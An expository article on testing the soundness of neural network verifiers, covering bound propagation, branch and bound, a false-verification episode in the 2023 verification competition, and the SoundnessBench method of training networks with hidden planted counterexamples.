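# Testing the soundness of neural network verifiers with hidden counterexamples

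## What a verifier promises and why a false claim can go unnoticed

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network behaves correctly on every input in a given region. Ordinary testing cannot do this. An image classifier may label ten thousand test photographs correctly and still mislabel a copy of one with imperceptible changes to its pixels, and there are far more such copies than anyone could test. Verifiers became practical for networks of useful size around 2017. Their developers had safety-critical uses in mind, and one widely used set of test problems comes from networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Since 2020, the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared the tools.

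A verifier is software and can have bugs. Some bugs only make it run slowly or stop too early. The dangerous ones make it return "verified" for a network that fails somewhere in the region. The user then has false assurance, usually with no sign that anything is wrong.

### The verification problem

A classifier takes an input x, which is a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses, and computes a score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. Write fᵢ(x) for the score of class i. An instance, meaning one test question for a verifier, consists of a network f, an original example x₀ with its correct class y, and a perturbation radius ε, the most by which each coordinate of x₀ may change. The allowed inputs form a box around x₀, written ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε. The margin at x is the correct class's score minus the best other class's score:

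h(x) = min over i ≠ y of ( f_y(x) − fᵢ(x) )

The verifier has to prove that the margin h(x) is positive for every x in the box. Any x in the box with h(x) ≤ 0 is a counterexample, and a single counterexample makes the property false.

Verifiers are usually compared on this robustness question, but other properties can be put in the same form. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) shows how to append a few layers to a network so that any and/or combination of linear conditions on its outputs becomes a condition on one number. Verification then amounts to checking whether that number's minimum is above zero.

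### A network small enough to check by hand

The same paper contains a toy network that shows where the difficulty lies. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and it computes

a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0)

b = max(−x₁ − x₂, 0)

z = −a − b

The operation max(·, 0), called a ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The task is to prove that the output z stays above −5.

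The simplest method computes a range for each unit, layer by layer. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −4 and 4, so a lies between 0 and 4. By the same reasoning, b lies between 0 and 4, so z ≥ −8. This bound is correct but useless, because −8 is below −5. No input brings z near −8. The unit a reaches 4 only at the corner (2, 2) and b only at the opposite corner, but the calculation loses this connection when it reduces each unit to its own range.

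Splitting on the sign of x₁ + x₂ restores it. Where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, b is 0 and a is at most 4, so z ≥ −4. Where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, a is 0 and b is at most 4, so again z ≥ −4. The two cases cover the whole box, which proves the property.

A tighter bound would have made the split unnecessary here. Let s = x₁ + x₂. For s between −4 and 4, max(s, 0) is at most (s + 4)/2, so a ≤ (s + 4)/2 and, by symmetry, b ≤ (−s + 4)/2. Adding the two inequalities cancels s and gives a + b ≤ 4 and z ≥ −4. Replacing a curved or bent function with straight lines that enclose it is called linear relaxation, and most modern verifiers rely on it. In deeper networks, the gaps between the lines and the true function add up, and splitting becomes necessary again.

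### Sound algorithms and sound programs

A verifier is sound if it never answers "verified" when a counterexample exists. It is complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. The range calculation above is sound but incomplete, because it could not settle a property that is true. According to *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025), exact methods are sound and complete but cannot handle large networks, while relaxation methods are fast and sound but raise false alarms. Exact verification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and even a complete verifier will often reach its time limit without an answer.

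Both words describe an algorithm on paper, and the code that implements it can still contain errors. Suppose a bug makes the upper end of every ReLU's range too small by 1. On the toy network, after the split, the program would compute z ≥ −3. It would then report "verified" for the property z > −3.5, which is false because the input (2, 2) gives z = −4. It would also report "verified" for z > −5, which is true. A developer who tested the program only on true properties would never find the bug.

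Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, draw the same distinction between a design that is rigorous in theory and an implementation that may not be. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) reports a run of MN-BaB, a verifier described as sound and complete, on networks with planted backdoors. On all but one of the backdoors, MN-BaB wrongly verified a robust accuracy of 97%, where robust accuracy is the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly throughout the box. MN-BaB uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results, and adds a small margin for the rounding error only in certain places.

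### How a verifier reaches its answer

Most current tools run the methods that need the least computation first, starting with an attack that searches for a counterexample. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It takes a point in the box, computes the direction in which a small change would lower the margin fastest, takes a step that way, and moves any coordinate that has left the box back to the nearest edge. It repeats this for a fixed number of steps, often from several random starting points. If the margin reaches zero or below, the input is a counterexample and the tool reports "falsified". (Competition files use SAT for "falsified", because some input satisfies the description of a counterexample, and UNSAT for "verified".) A failed attack does not prove the property, because gradient descent can settle in a local minimum of the margin and miss a lower one.

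Bound propagation comes next. In the linear form that Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, the tool starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each layer by straight-line bounds, until it has one linear function of the input that lies below the margin everywhere in the box:

h(x) ≥ A₀x + c ≥ A₀x₀ − ε‖A₀‖₁ + c

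The last expression is the lowest value the linear function takes in the box. Computing it requires no search, since ‖A₀‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. In the half of the toy problem where x₁ + x₂ is positive, z equals −x₁ − x₂. The centre of the box is (0, 0) and ε is 2, so the formula gives 0 − 2 × 2 = −4, as before. If the formula gives a positive number for a real network's margin, the tool can return "verified" and stop.

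If the bound is not positive, the tool uses branch and bound. It starts with a pool containing only the original problem. At each step it takes a subproblem from the pool, picks a neuron, splits that neuron's range in two and recomputes the bounds for each part. Parts with a positive bound are finished, and the others go back into the pool. The tool reports "verified" once the pool is empty, or gives no answer if it runs out of time first.

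How much the splitting adds depends on the network. Shi and colleagues tested a network with four layers of 100 neurons and sine functions in place of ReLUs. They verified 4 of 100 instances by bounds alone and 60 with branch and bound, at up to 300 seconds each. They had already removed every instance on which PGD found a counterexample, so they had neither a proof nor a counterexample for the remaining 40. A false "verified" is hardest to catch on instances like these.

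Some tools give the last stage to a general-purpose optimisation solver. They list the conditions a counterexample must satisfy (the input lies in the box, each layer computes what it should, the margin is zero or below) and use the solver to search for values that fit. If the solver returns "infeasible", meaning that no counterexample exists, the tool reports "verified". *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes an optional mode of this kind in Marabou, a verifier developed mainly at Stanford and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. After some preparatory bounding, Marabou passes the whole problem to Gurobi, a commercial solver. The soundness of the result then also depends on Gurobi and on the translation between the two programs.

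### Only one of the two answers can be checked

When a verifier returns "falsified", it also returns an input as a counterexample. Anyone can check this result without trusting the tool by confirming that the input lies in the box, running the network on it once and reading off the margin. A "verified" result normally comes with no evidence to check, and because it covers infinitely many inputs, checking it means doing the proof again. Marabou can write out a proof certificate for a separate program to check, but when Wu and colleagues described the feature, it worked with only some of the tool's functions.

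The competition's rules follow from this difference. The right answer to an instance is generally unknown in advance, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, so when tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must prove it. The organisers check its counterexample by running it through the network themselves. This rule seems fair, but it means that a "verified" answer stands until somebody produces an input that refutes it.

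An early comparison by Bunel and colleagues shows that a false counterexample is easier to catch than a false "verified" result. They ran several solvers on 500 properties of a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. One baseline, which gave the raw problem straight to Gurobi, returned several inputs that were not counterexamples, although the properties really were false. Bunel and colleagues traced the errors to very large constants in the encoding, which let the solver stop at a solution that the real network did not reproduce. They noticed because they checked each returned input and counted a violation only if the input was valid. A wrong "verified" would have left them no input to check, though on this network they might still have caught it, since most of the other solvers finished in about ten seconds and would have contradicted it.

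### Comparing tools with one another

Zhou and colleagues note that existing benchmarks, including the competition's, commonly rely on comparing one verifier's results with another's to catch false claims. An attack can replace the second verifier, and sometimes comparing the number of verified cases with the limit set by the attack is enough to reveal an error. Shi and colleagues compared published results for a network with nine layers of 100 neurons, tested on 100 handwritten digits. After the PGD attack, at most 92 digits remained that a sound verifier could verify, but a 2022 paper using Marabou had reported verifying 96. If both figures concern the same 100 digits, at least four of those verifications were false.

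The figure was noticeable because it exceeded the ceiling of 92. The best undisputed result in the comparison on the same network was 62, so a faulty tool could have claimed 30 more digits than that without exceeding the ceiling. Checking each digit separately would be stricter, but it would still test the tool only on the eight digits that PGD had ruled out.

Agreement between tools is also weaker evidence than it seems. Three of the seven entrants in 2023, including the top two, listed a licence for Gurobi, and programs that share a component can share its faults. Two agreeing answers are still better than one. But comparing tools cannot expose a false "verified" answer from one tool if every other tool runs out of time and no attack finds a counterexample. According to *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026), the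 competition assumes that the verifiers are sound and so treats an instance as robust when no tool has falsified it. A soundness test ought to examine that assumption.

False claims are hardest to notice in the best tools. New verifiers are meant to settle instances that older ones could not, and on those instances there are no older results to check their answers against. A bug that produces extra "verified" answers therefore looks like progress to anyone who sees only the results.

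### The vision transformer benchmark of 2023

This happened in the 2023 competition, as *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) records in a footnote and a table caption.

The benchmark came from the team behind α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won that year, which uses linear bound propagation and branch and bound. It used two small vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and combine information across them through an operation called attention. Attention multiplies computed quantities together and passes them through a function called softmax, and both operations are hard to bound. The images were small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection, and ε was 1/255, one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

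Before submitting the instances, the team removed those that a basic bounding method could already verify, because they would do little to distinguish the tools, and those on which an attack had found a counterexample. It kept 100 of the remaining instances per network and allowed 100 seconds for each. This filter was reasonable for comparing the tools' strength, but it removed every instance whose correct answer was known to be "falsified". Those instances would have been the easiest way to catch a tool that wrongly answered "verified".

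Marabou verified all 200 instances, and α,β-CROWN verified 79 of them. No other tool returned an answer on any instance, and no tool falsified one. Marabou was therefore the only tool to verify the other 121, and the scoring program recorded a perfect result with no penalties.

| | Verified | Falsified | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 79 | 0 | 121 |
| Five other tools | 0 | 0 | 200 each |

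In hindsight, the published data contain two hints. On every other scored benchmark that both tools were run on, Marabou verified no more instances than α,β-CROWN, and often far fewer, for example 34 against 194 on a set of database networks and 2 against 15 on a large image classifier. Marabou's running times on the transformers were also strangely even, between 12 and 15 seconds on every instance for one network and between 53 and 63 for the other. α,β-CROWN took about 7 seconds on one instance and over 40 on another, as expected if some proofs need more splitting than others. Neither hint is proof, because a tool can be better on some kinds of network than on others, and a method whose bounds were tight enough to need no search would also have even running times.

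After the competition, the α,β-CROWN team discovered that the result was unsound. For these networks, the competition version of Marabou first computed bounds and then encoded the problem for Gurobi. According to the footnote, Gurobi could return "Infeasible" on problems "where counter-examples are expected", which Marabou then reported as "verified". The underlying logic was valid, because there is no counterexample if nothing satisfies the description of one. The failure occurred in the software, where Marabou relied on Gurobi's result. The Marabou team was still working on a fix when the report came out.

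We can't tell from the competition's data how many of the 200 answers were false, because an unsound run can contain any number of true answers. The 79 that α,β-CROWN also verified are probably true, but the data don't show whether the other 121 are.

The organisers left the figures in the table, with a note that a later version might change them. Marabou finished second overall with 594.1 points, 100 of which came from this benchmark. Without those 100 points, it would have finished fourth. The following year, Wu and colleagues cited the second place to support their claim that Marabou was on a par with the best tools.

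The fault came to light because a rival team, which had built the benchmark and knew these networks well, investigated. The competition's own procedure could not have found it. If the organisers had known of a counterexample to just one of the 200 instances, and the attacks had missed it, they could have seen at the time that a perfect score was impossible. Zhou and colleagues, several of whom also worked on α,β-CROWN, cite the episode as a reason for building a benchmark of instances with hidden counterexamples.

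## Planting a counterexample and training the network around it

To catch false verifications like Marabou's in 2023, Zhou and colleagues pick a point near the edge of a region and train a network to misclassify it. They also train the network to correctly classify the other points that an attack finds in the region. They first posted the method in December 2024, and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it a year later.

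### What makes a counterexample hidden

Let x* be the planted point in the box around an original example x₀. The network has to misclassify x*, which means that some wrong class c scores at least as high as the correct class y:

f_y(x*) − f_c(x*) ≤ 0

"Verified" is then the wrong answer to the instance, whatever any tool reports.

Attacks on the same box also have to fail. If x̂ is the point that an attack such as PGD returns, the correct class must still win there:

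f_y(x̂) − fᵢ(x̂) > 0 for every wrong class i

The planted counterexample must be hard for attacks to find. Otherwise, in many tests, the verifier's own opening attack would find it, and the tool would correctly report "falsified" without running the bounding and splitting code, where a bug could produce a false "verified".

The two requirements are compatible only because attacks are imperfect, since a perfect attack would always return a point at least as bad as x*. A counterexample is therefore hidden only from particular attacks, run with a particular amount of effort. Zimmermann and colleagues had already planted adversarial examples in networks in 2022, but they wanted to expose weak attacks, so they did not need to hide them from strong ones.

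A small made-up network shows how both requirements can hold at once. It has ten inputs, each between −1 and 1. Write s for their sum, and let the margin be

h(x) = 1 + 0.01s − 12 · max(s − 9.8, 0)

If every input is 0.99, then s is 9.9 and the margin is 1 + 0.099 − 1.2 = −0.101, so this point is a counterexample. PGD will almost certainly miss it. Wherever s is below 9.8, the last term is zero and the margin falls slowly as the inputs get smaller. PGD therefore lowers every input to −1, where the margin is 0.9, and stops. It would have to start where s is above 9.8 to find the counterexample, and a random start has about a 3 in 10¹⁷ chance of landing there.

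Branch and bound doesn't have this difficulty. Splitting at s = 9.8 gives one part where the margin is at least 0.9 and another where it falls to −1.3. If a bug made the verifier lose the second part, it would report "verified", and no practical number of attack runs would reveal the error. A tester who knew about the point at 0.99 would see it immediately.

In this example, a single ReLU produces the dip in the margin, and the dip is visible in the formula. In a trained network, the dip usually comes from many neurons acting together, so the verifier needs more computation to decide the instance.

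### The data and the position of the planted point

For each network, Zhou and colleagues draw 20 random inputs, with every coordinate uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and label each input 0 or 1 at random. An input is either a list of 10 numbers or a 5 × 5 grid with one or three channels, which makes 25 or 75 numbers. There is no pattern to learn, so the network has to memorise the 20 labels. With only two classes, the margin is the difference between the two scores, and the wrong class at a planted point is always the other label.

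The perturbation radius ε is 0.2 or 0.5. At 0.5, each box covers a range of 1.0 in every coordinate, half the range of the data, so two boxes can easily overlap. If their examples have different labels, any input in the overlap is an unplanned counterexample for one of them. Zhou and colleagues redraw the data until no two boxes intersect. Redrawing matters most for the 10-number inputs with ε = 0.5, where 20 independent draws would produce about 11 overlapping pairs on average. With 75-number inputs, overlaps practically never occur.

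Ten of the 20 examples become unverifiable instances, and each receives one planted point. The other ten are regular instances without a planted point.

Zhou and colleagues create x* by shifting every coordinate of x₀ up or down at random, by between 0.98ε and ε. If ε is 0.2 and a coordinate of x₀ is 0.30, the planted coordinate is either between 0.496 and 0.500 or between 0.100 and 0.104. Since every coordinate is near one end of its range, x* is close to a corner of the box. They say they place x* far from x₀ because the network has to give the two points different labels.

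A box has two choices of end for each coordinate, so the number of corners doubles with every input:

| Inputs | Corners of the box | Share of the box's volume near any one corner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 25 | 2²⁵ ≈ 34 million | 10⁻⁵⁰ |
| 75 | 2⁷⁵ ≈ 3.8 × 10²² | 10⁻¹⁵⁰ |

The last column gives the chance that a uniformly random point lands in the small cell the planted point was drawn from. Each coordinate must fall in a band 0.02ε wide within a range of 2ε, a 1 in 100 chance, and all coordinates must do so at once. Even with 10 inputs, the chance is only 10⁻²⁰, too small for random sampling to be practical.

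These numbers are weaker evidence about gradient attacks. In its usual form for box-shaped regions, PGD moves every coordinate by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, so it often ends at a corner anyway. If the margin were a linear function of the input, PGD would go straight to the worst corner regardless of how many corners there were. Placing the point near a corner hides it from PGD only if the gradient over most of the box leads elsewhere, which depends on the training.

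The corner probably makes the training easier, though. Most of the neighbourhood of a corner lies outside the box, where neither requirement applies, so the planted point can be part of a much larger misclassified area. In the made-up network above, every input with a sum well above 9.8 gets the wrong class, but only a tiny part of that area is inside the box. A planted point in the middle would need correct predictions on all sides.

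### A loss that stops once the point is wrong

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network is from doing what its trainers want. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy. With two classes, it equals ln(1 + e^(−g)) when the desired class leads the other by g points. Widening the lead always lowers this loss, which never reaches zero.

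Zhou and colleagues found that a large lead for the wrong class at x* made the planted point more obvious to attacks. They therefore replaced cross-entropy at the planted points with a hinge loss, which becomes exactly zero once the wrong class leads by a small amount λ. In terms of the condition that x* has to meet, it is

L_CEX = average over planted points of max(0, f_y(x*) − f_c(x*) + λ)

They set λ to 0.01. Suppose the correct class scores 1.20 at x* and the wrong class 1.18. The loss is 1.20 − 1.18 + 0.01 = 0.03, and training reduces it by raising the wrong score or lowering the correct one. Once the wrong class reaches 1.21, the loss is 1.20 − 1.21 + 0.01 = 0 and the hinge has no further effect. Cross-entropy at the same scores would be about 0.69, and its slope would still be half its maximum. If the wrong class led by 1, the slope would still be more than a quarter of the maximum.

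The paper describes the aim as a lead between 0 and λ. The hinge alone enforces only the lower bound. It is zero for a lead of 0.01 and also for a lead of 5, so it never reduces an excessive lead. Only the other half of the training, which penalises wrong predictions at points that an attack finds in the box, can do that.

The printed formula for this loss matches the one above except that it compares the wrong class's score at the planted point x* with the correct class's score at the unperturbed input x₀. As a result, the printed loss can be zero even when x* is not a counterexample. Suppose the correct class scores 1.20 at x₀ and the wrong class scores 1.21 at x*. The printed loss is then zero, but if the correct class scores 1.30 at x*, the network classifies x* correctly.

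This is probably a notation error. The text around the formula says that the loss should make x* satisfy the condition for a counterexample, and the trained networks misclassified all 260 planted points. The ground truth doesn't depend on the formula, because Zhou and colleagues run every finished network on its planted points and discard any points it classifies correctly. A new implementation should take both scores at x*, but anyone reproducing the original networks should follow the released training script rather than the printed formula.

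### Why the two halves of the training conflict

The other half of the loss comes from adversarial training, a standard way of making networks robust. In each epoch, or pass over the training data, an attack searches the box around every example for the perturbation that does the most damage. The trainer then adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy at those perturbed inputs. Repeating this should leave the attack with nothing to find. Zhou and colleagues apply it to all 20 examples, including the ten with a planted point, and add the result to the hinge loss with equal weight:

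L = L_CEX + L_adv

The two losses conflict most directly at x* itself, if the attack happens to find it. The hinge in L_CEX then raises the wrong class's score at this point while the adversarial loss lowers it. The hinge is stronger while the wrong class's lead is below λ = 0.01. L_CEX averages over ten planted points, so each contributes a slope of 1/10 with respect to the score difference. L_adv averages over 20 examples, and the slope of cross-entropy is never more than 1, so one example contributes at most 1/20. Beyond λ, the hinge is zero and the adversarial loss pushes the lead back down, so the lead should settle close to λ.

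With cross-entropy in place of the hinge, the same calculation gives a different result. The two slopes at x* balance when

(1/10) · 1/(1 + e^g) = (1/20) · e^g/(1 + e^g)

which gives e^g = 2 and a lead of about 0.69, nearly 70 times λ. This is also the most favourable case, in which the attack has found the planted point exactly and returns it every time. If the attack misses the point, nothing stops the lead from growing further. The calculation considers only the scores at x* and ignores the fact that all the training points share the same weights, so it is a rough guide to what happens in a real network.

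A larger lead makes the misclassified area wider, and so easier to find, unless the network's scores also change more steeply. Zhou and colleagues measured how close the planted points lie to the decision boundary, where the two classes tie, by using PGD to look for the nearest correctly classified input. For a vision transformer with 75 inputs and ε = 0.2, the average distance was 0.00073 in the coordinate that changed most. For a convolutional network with 25 inputs and ε = 0.5, it was 0.00026. The true distances may be smaller, since PGD may not have found the nearest input.

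If the wrong class leads by about 0.01 at the transformer's planted points, a lead of 0.69 with the same steepness would put the boundary about 0.05 from each point, or a quarter of ε. The region of counterexamples around each point would then be a much larger target.

The attack's step size probably matters as well. The repository that Zhou and colleagues published with the benchmark sets a parameter named alpha, the usual symbol for PGD step size, to 0.1ε by default. For the transformer this is 0.02, about 27 times the average distance from a planted point to the boundary. An attack with steps this long can pass over the misclassified area without evaluating the network inside it.

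This suggests how a planted point survives training. Whenever the attack finds a misclassified input in a box, the next weight updates move the network toward classifying it correctly, so after thousands of epochs the remaining errors are mostly ones this attack does not reach. Training does not rule out other counterexamples in the box, so there may be some that nobody planted. These do no harm on an unverifiable instance, where "verified" is already the wrong answer.

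### Remembering the last 300 epochs

Ordinary adversarial training produced no hidden counterexamples in the settings that Zhou and colleagues compared. It uses each perturbation in one epoch and then replaces it with a new one. That is normally an advantage, because training on new attacks keeps the network from memorising a few of them.

Using only one perturbation per box kept the training from converging here. The network has to be wrong at x* and right at nearby points, and the same weights affect its scores at both. Correcting the prediction at the current perturbation can shift the misclassified area to another part of the box, perhaps to an input that the network classified correctly a few epochs earlier. The next attack finds the new error, and the next update moves it again. The loss includes only the current perturbation, so it doesn't penalize errors at the earlier ones.

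Zhou and colleagues solved this with what they call a perturbation sliding window. For each example i, they keep a list Wᵢ of the perturbations from the most recent epochs, up to 300 of them. A new perturbation joins the list in every epoch, and once the list is full, the oldest drops out. The adversarial loss is an average over the whole list:

L_adv = (1/20) Σᵢ (1/|Wᵢ|) Σ_{δ in Wᵢ} CE( f(x₀ᵢ + δ), yᵢ )

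Here CE is cross-entropy, |Wᵢ| is the number of perturbations in the list, and the first sum runs over the 20 examples. When the lists are full, every update uses 20 × 300 = 6,000 perturbed inputs and the ten planted points. An update that fixed a current error but reintroduced one from 50 epochs ago would now raise the loss.

Most perturbations in the list are no longer the worst ones for the current weights, because the attack found them against earlier versions of the network. They are still useful because they mark places where the network has failed before and might fail again. However, the network sees the same inputs many times and may overfit, meaning that it fits those inputs without learning anything that carries over to new data. Zhou and colleagues accept this because the networks will be used only to test verifiers.

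Training runs for 5,000 epochs with Adam, a standard optimiser. The learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, rises from zero to 0.001 during the first half and falls back to zero during the second. To find each perturbation, PGD makes up to 150 restarts from random points, with 150 steps each. With 20 examples, training a single network takes up to 450,000 gradient computations per epoch, or about 2.25 billion over the whole run. Adversarial training normally uses only a few steps, and such a thorough attack would be hard to run on a large network.

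It is still weaker than the attacks Zhou and colleagues run afterwards to decide which counterexamples count as hidden. Of the 260 planted points, 206 did.

### How much each technique contributes

Zhou and colleagues tested the hinge loss and the window by removing or weakening one at a time. They used their simplest convolutional network with two input sizes and two radii, and trained five networks with different random seeds for each combination. The table gives the average number of hidden counterexamples per network, out of ten planted.

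| ε | Inputs | Hinge, window of 300 | Cross-entropy, window of 300 | Hinge, window of 100 | Hinge, window of 10 | Hinge, window of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25 | 6.2 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 75 | 10.0 | 1.2 | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 7.4 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 5.8 | 0 | 6.6 | 0 | 0 |

A window of 1 epoch, which is ordinary adversarial training, produced no instances in any of the 20 runs, even with the hinge loss. A window of 10 epochs did no better, but a window of 100 produced a usable number. The experiment does not show where between 10 and 100 epochs the window becomes long enough to help.

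The hinge loss matters almost as much. Networks trained with cross-entropy and a full window had 0.7 hidden counterexamples on average, compared with 7.35 for the complete method. Cross-entropy succeeded occasionally, so capping the lead isn't necessary, but a tester using cross-entropy would have to train about ten times as many networks to get the same number of instances.

The evidence for choosing 300 over 100 is weaker. The longer window was better in three of the four settings and slightly worse in the fourth (5.8 against 6.6). With five runs per setting, a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

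The table also suggests that the number of corners is not the only thing that determines how well the planted points stay hidden. At ε = 0.2, going from 25 to 75 inputs raised the average from 6.2 to 10.0, which means that every planted point stayed hidden in all five runs. At ε = 0.5, the same change lowered the average from 7.4 to 5.8, even though it increased the number of corners from 34 million to about 4 × 10²².

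All of this concerns one network design, and Zhou and colleagues also kept the cap fixed at λ = 0.01 and the placement between 0.98ε and ε. These values may not work for planting counterexamples in a very different network.

### Nine designs and 26 networks

A verifier needs separate code for each kind of operation in a network. It uses one set of straight lines to bound a ReLU and a different set to bound a smooth curve, and it needs other rules for attention. Tests on networks without a given operation will not reveal a bug in the code for that operation. SoundnessBench therefore covers nine network designs, most of them in several versions with different input sizes and radii.

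| Design | Hidden layers | Activation | Inputs | ε | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN 1 Conv | 1 convolution, then 1000, 100 and 20 neurons | ReLU | 25, 75 | 0.2, 0.5 | 4 |
| CNN 2 Conv | 2 convolutions, then the same | ReLU | 25, 75 | 0.2, 0.5 | 4 |
| CNN 3 Conv | 3 convolutions, then the same | ReLU | 25, 75 | 0.2, 0.5 | 4 |
| CNN AvgPool | 1 convolution, average pooling, then the same | ReLU | 25, 75 | 0.2, 0.5 | 4 |
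| CNN Tanh | as CNN 1 Conv | tanh | 25, 75 | 0.2 | 2 |
| CNN Sigmoid | as CNN 1 Conv | sigmoid | 25, 75 | 0.2 | 2 |
| MLP 4 Hidden | 100, 1000, 1000, 1000 and 20 neurons | ReLU | 10 | 0.2, 0.5 | 2 |
| MLP 5 Hidden | as above, with one more layer of 1000 | ReLU | 10 | 0.2, 0.5 | 2 |
| ViT | vision transformer with 2 attention heads | ReLU | 25, 75 | 0.2 | 2 |

A convolution slides small filters, here 3 × 3, over the grid of inputs. Average pooling replaces each 3 × 3 block of values with its mean. Tanh and sigmoid are smooth S-shaped functions used in place of the ReLU. In an MLP, every neuron connects to all the neurons in the next layer. Both MLPs have one more hidden layer than their names suggest. The transformer is a modified version of a design that the α,β-CROWN team had used in its own verification work, and it treats each cell of the 5 × 5 grid as a separate patch.

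The inputs are tiny compared with those of practical image classifiers. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, over 40 times as many as the largest input here. Zhou and colleagues compare their approach to fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of artificial inputs. Fuzzing inputs don't have to resemble anything a real user would enter, as long as they make the program fail. Likewise, a wrong bound is an error whether the verifier computes it for random numbers or photographs.

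Large networks would also make the test less sensitive. A verifier that runs out of time or does not support some part of the network gives no answer, so the test cannot show whether it is unsound. Even at this scale, the verifiers that Zhou and colleagues ran often reached their time limit. On larger networks, verifiers would return fewer "verified" answers, both true and false, and fewer tools could be tested.

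The networks are large relative to their inputs, however. MLP 4 Hidden has about 2.1 million weights and 3,120 hidden neurons, and its training data consist of 20 examples with ten numbers each. This spare capacity probably helps the network fit ten narrow exceptions and still answer correctly at thousands of attacked points around them. A verifier that splits on neurons also has many to choose from, while one that splits the input range has only ten coordinates to handle. The same network can therefore be hard for one search strategy and manageable for another.

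The small scale limits what the benchmark can catch. Some errors may appear only in deep networks, where rounding errors build up over many layers, or in operations that none of the nine designs contains. Testers can train networks for these cases with the published code, which takes the design and radius as options, but they have to check that each new planted point is a counterexample and that attacks miss it.

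### Why half the instances are decoys

The benchmark includes regular instances because, if every instance had a planted counterexample, a developer would know that "verified" was always the wrong answer. A tool could then pass by never giving that answer, or by treating the benchmark as a special case. The regular instances come from the same random distribution, use the same networks and are handled the same way in adversarial training. The description of a single instance (the network, example, label and radius) does not identify which kind it is.

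A verifier that never answers "verified" on the unverifiable instances may be sound, or it may be too weak to finish any proof on these networks. Its results on the regular instances help distinguish the two. But those results can't show that a particular "verified" answer is right, because a regular instance may still have a counterexample that nobody planted, and adversarial training doesn't prove robustness. Troxell and colleagues avoid this problem by constructing robust instances mathematically, so that the true answer is known.

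Decoys give weaker protection in the public version of the benchmark. The evaluation script in the repository has to distinguish the two kinds of instance to report separate rates for them, so a developer can use it to tell them apart. This is harmless for developers who want to find their own bugs. For a competition, or any test where entrants gain from a good score, the organisers would do better to train new networks and keep the planted points secret until the results are in.

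## Checking that the counterexample is real and that attacks miss it

After training, each network has ten planted points, some of which are unusable. Zhou and colleagues apply three checks in order and keep only the instances that pass all of them.

1. The network must classify the original example x₀ correctly. Otherwise x₀ is itself a counterexample, and it sits at the centre of the box, where an attack can hardly miss it.
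2. The network must misclassify the planted point x*. The point lies in the box by construction, since no coordinate moved by more than ε.
3. Strong attacks on the box must find no counterexample.

Only the second check establishes the ground truth, except in cases so close that rounding error could change the result. The other two test whether the instance is hard enough to be useful. Regular instances have no planted point, so they go through only the first and third checks.

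### The attacks in the filter

The first attack is PGD with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each. That makes 5 million gradient computations per box, over 200 times as many as the attack used in each epoch of training.

However, the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that PGD with a fixed step size stops making progress after a few iterations unless the steps are extremely small, and steps that small gave no better results. So the 1,000 starting points probably matter more than the 5,000 steps.

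The second part of the filter is AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in the same paper. It runs four attacks with settings fixed in advance, so that a careless choice of settings cannot weaken the test:

- APGD-CE is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the box. At certain checkpoints it halves the step if progress has slowed, and goes back to the best point so far. CE stands for cross-entropy, the loss it tries to raise.
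- APGD-DLR runs the same search on another loss, the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Cross-entropy can give a gradient that rounds to zero when a network is very confident, and this ratio avoids the problem.
- FAB looks for the smallest change to x₀ that alters the prediction.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps the ones that help.

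In the standard version of AutoAttack, the first three attacks use 100 iterations per run and the last uses 5,000 queries, far fewer than 5 million gradient computations. AutoAttack is useful here because it combines different attacks. In an example from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022), PGD left a published defence with a robust accuracy of 32%, while APGD reduced it to 8% and FAB to below 1%.

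One difficulty in repeating the filter on the SoundnessBench networks is that APGD-DLR cannot run as published, because the DLR loss needs a third class score and these networks have only two classes. Leaving it out makes little difference, because with two classes, cross-entropy and any replacement for DLR would both depend only on the margin. Both would push each coordinate in the same direction, so the two searches would take the same path unless the cross-entropy gradient rounded to zero.

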